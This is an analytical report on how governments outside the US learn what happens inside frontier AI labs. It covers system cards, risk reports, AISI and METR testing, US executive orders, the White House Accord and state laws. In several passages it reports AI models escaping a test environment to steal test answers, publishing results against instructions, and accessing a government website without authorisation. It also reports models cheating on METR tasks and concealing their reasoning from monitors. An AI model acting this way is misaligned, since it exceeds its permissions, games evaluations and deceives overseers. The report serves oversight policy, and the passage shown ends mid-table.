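# How governments learn what happens inside frontier AI labs, and why the labs' own reports are not enough

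## What other governments need to know about a frontier lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab's host government is the one with legal authority over it in its home country, which for these three is the United States. Every other government is an outside government. Its ministries may depend on the lab's models, and its citizens may be harmed when one goes wrong, but it has no authority over the buildings where the lab trains and tests them.

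Most of what an outside government knows comes from self-disclosure, meaning information that a lab chooses, words and releases itself, whether or not the law requires it. This is usually a system card, which a lab publishes with a new model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Because system cards come out with products, they leave a gap in what governments know about internal deployment, which is a lab's use of a model on its own code and experiments. A lab can do this months before it sells the model, or without ever selling it.

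Models can do harm at that stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* recounts two incidents that OpenAI disclosed within two days in July 2026. Neither involved a version that the public could use. In one, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and "an even more capable pre-release model" escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The database held the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

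Britain was early to create a state body for this problem, founding the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models by agreement with the labs. Much of the evidence on what an outside government can learn comes from its experience.

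### From the researchers to a foreign capital

OpenAI said in a joint statement with Anthropic that in 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The researchers learned of the result first, and they knew only what their tests could show. This result was mathematical, so a second expert could confirm it unusually easily. Findings about a model's conduct are harder to confirm. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or had produced explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. If that is right, a lab's own information about its models can be wrong before anyone decides to withhold it.

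Management then decides whom to tell. Some of the same employees, speaking anonymously, feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. The companies gave Axios a different picture. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Both companies reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government, "promptly" in OpenAI's word, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long they took to report.

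The host government then had a say in what everyone else was told. The companies describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when". Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency said the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. The labs also withheld their methods, which is understandable because publishing them would help attackers.

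An outside government relying on these statements had enough information to decide to move its systems sooner to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption based on different mathematics. It did not have enough to rank its own systems by exposure or to estimate how soon another country's researchers might find the same weaknesses. Allied agencies may have heard more in private, but the companies mention only the American government in their statement.

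In that case, the information arrived late and with less detail. In September 2026, the host government held up access altogether. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico the reason was that these are American companies and Washington treats every new frontier model this way.

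AISI had already missed one model that month, Claude Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had not given the institute the model to test, the first time the company had left it out of pre-release evaluations.

The interruption seems to have been short. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The labs give AISI access voluntarily, and the September request put that access in doubt without any new law.

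A host government can also be an unreliable source for other governments because it has learned little itself. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, is a testing body in the Commerce Department now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. If allies may not begin their reviews until a body of that size has finished its own, any backlog there will delay them.

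Some governments can question a lab's leaders directly instead of relying on the lab's host government. Prime Minister Andy Burnham telephoned the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind on 28 November and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such calls bypass Washington, but the information still comes from the labs' management, and few countries can count on having such a call returned.

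### What to ask for, and why

An official with limited access needs to know which facts would change a decision. Six kinds of information matter most, and a government cannot fully observe any of them from abroad.

| What the government needs to know | Decision it serves | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of unreleased models | When to warn businesses and strengthen networks | Nothing, until the lab announces the model or grants access |
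| Share of AI research done by AI | How quickly rules, budgets and defences must be ready | Only the figures that labs publish |
| Large training runs | When to ask for tests; whether a promised pause is real | Data centres and their power supply, but not what the chips are computing |
| Safeguards | Whether public services may use a model; what misuse to expect | Behaviour of released versions, but not controls on internal ones |
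| Security of model weights | Whether to plan for a hostile state holding the model | Almost nothing; a theft may leave no public trace |
| Incidents | Whether to search government networks, warn victims or restrict a product | Damage that a victim notices, but not near misses or causes |

Capabilities come first in the table because early knowledge of them has already proved useful. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. It released findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express). That same month, two British ministers wrote to business leaders that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before (Kendall and Jarvis 2026,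 *AI cyber threats*). A government without its own test results would have to take the company's word for the threat when sending such a letter.

Testing a lab's public models is a poor substitute for testing its unreleased ones, because public models give only a lower bound on what the lab has. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarises Axios reporting, based on anonymous sources, that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. The size of the gap is unknown.

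The only numbers on the share of research done by AI come from the labs' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside frontier labs.

Training runs, the long computations that produce a model, are partly visible because they need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, but the purpose of the computation is much harder to see. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV. A government abroad that wanted to use those six weeks could watch a data centre run at full power throughout and still not know whether the chips were training that model, training another one or serving customers.

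Anyone with an account can probe a released model's safeguards, and skilled testers learn a good deal that way. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, and a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Officials should therefore ask how much work an attack takes, since the answer to whether a model has safeguards will nearly always be yes. These findings don't apply to internal versions. Transformer noted that labs often run evaluations on "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's guardrails.

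Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the protections the lab has built around it. A foreign ministry deciding whether to plan for a stolen model has little public evidence of how well labs guard their weights, and is relying on a leak. The Financial Times reported in December, citing two people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of five security levels on a Rand Corporation scale. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

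Incidents come to light when someone outside the lab is affected and notices, as happened with Hugging Face and with the Australian government website whose files an OpenAI model accessed without authorisation. Even then, the victim sees the intrusion but not the instructions, model or failed control behind it. In a letter that UK Parliament published after the Hugging Face case, ministers were asked what reporting requirements apply to such incidents, whether those requirements are adequate, and how much confidence the government has in developers' own tests before deployment.

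### The AISI letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's two directors gave the institute's view of this position in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day and cited it before a parliamentary committee. Its central judgement is that if development continues as it is going now, AI may outrun people's means of supervising it and keeping it in check. The directors qualified this judgement with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", which Burnham read out and The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

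The business outlet Inc. Russia gave a fuller account of the letter, paraphrased in Russian, so the wording is not the directors' own. According to that account, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for several months before public release, and some of those models may never be released. State bodies and independent researchers therefore risk learning late what AI can do. Developers decide for themselves how much danger from their products is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. AISI has had more access than almost any other outside body, so if it finds that external checking is often impossible, a government with no testing agreement should expect to do worse.

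According to the same account, the directors do not know when AI development will speed up, or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could present models' inability to interpret ambiguous results on their own. The directors also acknowledge that much of the statistical evidence rests on the developers' internal assessments.

That last admission matters to anyone who cites the letter, because the letter mixes two kinds of evidence. In its own measurements, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Days after the letter, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved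 its hardest simulated network attack (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

The companies supplied the figures on AI-led research. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of research tasks in August 2026, and OpenAI estimated how much work each researcher hands to AI agents. AISI had the labs' data for these figures but has published no test of its own to support them. The directors' statement that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" draws on both AISI's tests and the companies' data, but the part about what happens inside the labs relies on the companies' data, which is weaker evidence. An official can cite the cyber measurements as a government tester's findings, but should attribute the research figures to the company that reported them.

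### Correctness and completeness

If a lab agreed to answer every item in the table, it would do so in a declaration, a formal statement about its models, computing power, risks or incidents. The government receiving the declaration would need to establish separately its correctness (whether what it says is true) and its completeness (whether it includes everything it should).

A lab could declare three models to a foreign government and describe each truthfully, but leave out a fourth that its staff use every day to write code. Inspectors could test the three declared models for as long as they liked and would find every figure correct, even though the declaration was incomplete. If the lab had instead declared all four models but understated what the fourth can do, a good test of that model could have exposed the error.

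The omission of the fourth model is harder to find because the declaration contains no statement about it to test. More access to the three declared models does not help. The inspectors need other evidence, such as computing power that the three models do not account for, an employee who talks, or an incident. They also need a clear rule about which models the lab must declare. If the agreement covers only models that the lab intends to sell, the lab can leave out the fourth and still submit a complete declaration, and the government will not learn what it wanted to know.

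In 2026, AISI knew that Mythos 5.1 existed because Anthropic had announced it, but could not test the company's claims about it. The Hugging Face break-in, also in 2026, involved an "even more capable pre-release model" that was not on any public list of OpenAI's products. An outside government that relied on such lists would have learned of the model only when OpenAI explained the attack.

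## How to read what labs publish about themselves

An official who wants to know about a foreign lab's models usually starts with the lab's website. The documents there differ in what they cover and how quickly they go out of date.

| Document | What it contains | When it appears | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests, known risks and safeguards of one model | Usually with the model's release | The lab |
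| Safety framework | The lab's policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards | Whenever the lab adopts or revises it | The lab |
| Risk report | The lab's argument about how dangerous its models are, given its safeguards | At intervals; Anthropic issued reports for February and August 2026 | The lab, sometimes with an outside review |
| Answers to the Hiroshima Process questionnaire | The company's general practices on risk, security, governance and incidents | When the company volunteers them | The OECD sets the questions; the company writes the answers |

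Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. Some laws now require labs to publish such documents, but the labs' staff still write them.

The questionnaire grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on good conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened it to companies in February 2025. Every company gets the same questions, so an official can compare companies' answers, which is hard to do with system cards. But the answers describe how a company generally works and don't have to mention any particular model it uses internally.

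### Checking a report before using it

A reader should first check which models a document covers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the report that spring. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. A government reading the February report in May would therefore have found no claims about that model.

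A model's name can also refer to several versions. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. Tests of the finished model show how it behaves for customers, while tests of the railfree version come closer to showing what the model could do for the lab's own staff or for someone who stole it.

Who ran a test, and on what terms, also affects how to read the results. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result. It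 also said OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Officials who pass on METR's findings should include these terms.

Impressive numbers can make it hard to notice what a lab has left out. Anthropic disclosed in September that about 30,000 agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. A monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. That is over 20,000 blocked actions. The figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor let through. To judge that, a government would need results from trials in which people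 planted harmful actions and counted the ones the monitor missed.

Comparing a report with the one before it often reveals more than reading either alone. Anthropic's system cards estimate how much faster its models are improving than they used to. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. On 5 November METR, which had worked with the company's internal data from mid-August to late October, published a figure of 1.9. METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to new, unreleased models it had included, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so part of the apparent rise came from a change in which models were counted.

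The explanation for the speed-up also changed. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic credited the faster progress to human research, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne. In November, METR's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Both may be right, because METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. But by the autumn, a briefing that still relied on the earlier explanation would have misled its readers.

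Labs' internal use of AI needs a separate check. METR's estimate drew on three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi pointed out, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Even a ministry that carefully charted the scores of released models could have missed the acceleration.

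### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is an estimate of the length of task that a model would complete in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR bases the estimate on how consistently the model completes each of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. A task's length is the time a person would need to do it, however long the model takes.

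GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the method's result depended on how METR scored those attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

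| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although both are based on the same model and the same attempts. Long tasks are especially informative about a strong model, but excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of them, so the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

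None of the scoring rules is obviously right. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may mark down a model that could have solved the task honestly, but if it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work the model didn't do. METR added that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so another tester might have seen a different rate. It considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

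A government could conclude that this model often broke the rules of its tests and that METR had not found the limit of its ability on long software tasks. It could also cite METR's judgement that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. But METR's own measurements had failed here, so the independent tester based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

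A government could not use these results to place GPT-5.6 Sol on a trend line. It also could not treat the 11.3 hours as proof that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, although Transformer noted that the two had similar scores under the standard rule. The briefing should give all three figures and explain why they differ, because a minister who saw only the 11.3 hours would probably be reassured, while the 270 hours alone might prompt an emergency meeting.

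The most useful finding was arguably the cheating. METR published its account on 26 June. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them, and that tests before release could not settle the question. In July, copies of the model helped break into the Hugging Face database that held a test's answers. An official who read the document in June would have known that this model looked for answers where it was not allowed to, but could not have predicted the break-in.

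### How much AI research AI is doing

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of the company's AI research its Claude models perform. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

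The ratings follow a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

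The rise is large, and if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, it would be hard to dismiss as noise. A government could then reasonably conclude that staff were handing Claude bigger pieces of work than they had in the winter. It should be more cautious about the 26% figure itself, because the worker and the judge were both Claude models and may share blind spots about what counts as leading. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outside researchers could check the figure by rating a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks by hand and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

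The scale also gives a task no credit just below AL4 and full credit just above it. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them above it together. The list of tasks came from July's records, and the mix of work may have been different in February.

The 26% does not mean that Anthropic's research is 26% faster or that it needs 26% fewer people. It also does not mean that the company is about a quarter of the way to AI that builds its successor alone, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

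OpenAI took another approach eleven days before Anthropic. It added up the hours coding agents ran across its research organisation and compared them with the hours people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Someone who keeps four agents running all day generates four agent-workdays even if three of them produce nothing useful.

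OpenAI also measured whether its agents succeeded, using an AI classifier to judge outcomes and leaving out cases with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

| Measure | What it counts | What could raise it without faster progress |
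|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index: 26% in August | Share of research work that Claude leads | A more generous AI judge, or a different list of tasks |
| OpenAI's runtime ratio: 3.1 in mid-August | Hours that agents run per hour of human work | Slow, duplicated or failed work by agents |
| OpenAI's success rate: rising from January to July | Tasks with a clear outcome that agents complete | Researchers handing over tasks that suit agents better |
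| METR's speed-up at Anthropic: 1.9 times | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | Gains limited to tasks that are easy to check |

These measures can't be converted into one another. An agent at OpenAI that works for eight hours and fails adds a full workday to the runtime ratio, but a similar failure would not raise Anthropic's index. The companies may also count different people, since OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including some who manage projects or build infrastructure. A government therefore can't tell from these figures which company has automated more. It can only follow each company's figure over time, provided the company keeps its method the same.

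The largest productivity estimate in circulation, which is also the weakest, comes from informal Slack polls in October. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

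Outside experiments give a less dramatic picture, though of a different sort of work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team that included co-authors from AISI gave AI agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use, and six days. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and answered criticism mostly by adding caveats. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the result fits the minimal share of high-level planning in the output of OpenAI's agents, and is a good reason not to read "leads 26%" as "has 26% of the ideas".

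### When a lab rewrites its own standard

A lab can change its safety framework, so outsiders cannot rely on it as a fixed standard for holding the lab to account. Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, but the rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

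A foreign government that had counted on the pledge had no say in the change. A statement by Anthropic that it was following its policy also committed the company to less in March than in January. Officials should therefore keep dated copies of every framework and note which version was in force when a lab reported on its compliance.

In return, the new policy introduced regular risk reports, whose claims are definite enough for outsiders to dispute. Anthropic has also set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe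 the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company in part. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, said after reading their report in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. So even when the wording of a standard stays the same, a lab and its reviewers can disagree over whether the lab has reached it, and the lab's answer determines what it does next.

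The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November suggests that Anthropic may hold back even when its policy does not require it to. But a government could not have predicted the delay from the policy.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how much AI companies publish. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere give each company a point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the computing power used in training. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the large frontier developers scored in the middle.

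Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, because the researchers added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The subjects that companies keep secret are more informative than the average score. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. Training compute is among the things an outside government most needs to know.

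A high score means a company publishes a lot, but the researchers do not check whether what it publishes is true. They also score each company on its flagship model, so a lab loses no points for not disclosing a stronger one that it uses internally. IBM's score of 95 reflects well on IBM, but a security ministry can learn little from it about the labs it worries about.

### What self-disclosure is worth

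Despite these faults, the labs' publications are still the best source on several questions, because nobody else has the data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The argument is convenient for a company, but METR's work supports it, since the acceleration became clear only with the scores of unreleased models. Labs also publish quickly. A system card usually comes out on the day a model is released, whereas METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce its assessment.

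Labs sometimes publish facts that don't serve their interests. Besides disclosing hacking incidents, OpenAI reported in September what happened when it restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced unreleased model, over possible cyber risks. In the week after the new rules of 7 August, the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total capacity used in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. No foreign government could have found this out by watching data centres. The finding is also awkward for any lab that wants credit for a pause, because it shows how easily computing power moves to other work.

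A lab's admission of a problem deserves more weight than a reassurance. KSL reported that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

It is not always clear which way commercial pressure would bias a lab's reports. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Fast progress could attract investors but also bring regulation, so a self-interested company might have reason to shade the figures in either direction. OpenAI had a clearer incentive, because it had announced the previous autumn that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. That month it declared, by its own measurements, that it had one.

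Labs also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published assessment. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The safety concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would help the least careful developers too. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason contributed. A government can at least ask the lab what kind of evidence it removed and whether the conclusion depends on it, which the lab can answer without revealing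 the sensitive details.

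## What the host government collects, and why others cannot rely on it

A government can order a lab in its own country to hand over evidence that the lab keeps from the public. The United States did this from October 2023 to January 2025 under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single calculations by a chip. A computing cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need about twelve days of continuous work to do that many.

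The companies also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. Because the duty started with training, it covered unreleased models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress has not put a similar duty into law.

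De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that a lab can keep a training run just below the reporting threshold, or make a model much more capable after training with methods that need little computing. Even so, under the old rule federal officials learned when a very large run was planned, and no federal rule provides that information now.

### The voluntary federal review

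Trump set up his own system on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order followed months of argument within the administration. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), some officials feared AI-assisted hacking, while others feared that safety reviews would slow the industry. The resulting review is voluntary for labs.

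The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems, and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". A lab can ask whether a model it is still developing reaches that level, and the NSA's director decides. If the answer is yes, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days. The lab and the government can then choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

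The 30 days come before the planned release to those partners. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) instead places them before the public release, which may come weeks after the partner release. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

A lab that builds a model only for its own researchers has no planned release date to count back from. It could still approach the government, but nothing in the order would prompt it to. The tests also cover only cyber capability. A model that could do most of a lab's research, or that hid its reasoning from staff, would not count as a covered model unless it was also very good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that a major developer might decline to take part, the agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find a problem.

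The agencies had until 1 August to work out the detailed framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, they met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that by September the large companies had read it but most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its publication.

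The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents labs from sharing their models with foreign governments. For an outside government, that may be the most important unknown in the American system. The published order doesn't mention foreign governments, but it makes the US government's access subject to nondisclosure and confidentiality requirements, so an American official who wanted to warn an ally about a model might first need the lab's consent.

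In practice the review is less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked for the limit. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing. The think tank leans left and often criticises Trump, but OpenAI's own statement confirms the government request that much of the paper's argument depends on.

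American officials can therefore expect fuller answers from a lab than a voluntary rule would normally produce. But what they learn depends on what they think to ask and on each company's relationship with the administration in power.

CAISI also tests models under separate agreements. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave CAISI's parent institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results, and they did not cover every frontier company. CAISI still published some of its assessments, which were the only part of its work that foreign governments could use without asking anyone. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing them, according to De Mooy. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety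 Are Reporting* (2026) says that members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments were no longer published.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

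Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Staff monitor the company's models in training and in use, and try to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Both send their findings to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that managers fix any problems.

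The findings go to the board, and the Accord creates no regular report to the government. Nor does the government appoint the auditor or prescribe a common method of testing. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance. If a signatory's board committee learned that an internal model had deceived its monitors, the Accord would give American officials no better claim to that finding than British officials would have.

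The Accord does at least have deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January deadline. From February, an official abroad can ask each signatory who its auditor is, which models the auditor examined, and whether any were for internal use only. The company doesn't have to answer, but a refusal would be informative because the deadlines are public.

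### Three state laws

Most binding duties on American labs come from the states. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to be open about safety and report incidents, and they protect whistleblowers. The main difference is that Illinois also requires independent audits.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
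|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers; take the thresholds from the final text |
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident; large developers also send regular summaries of internal-use risk | A safety incident | A safety incident |
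| Whether internal use counts | Yes | Largely follows California's approach, after amendments in 2026 | Take from the final text |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Take from the final text |
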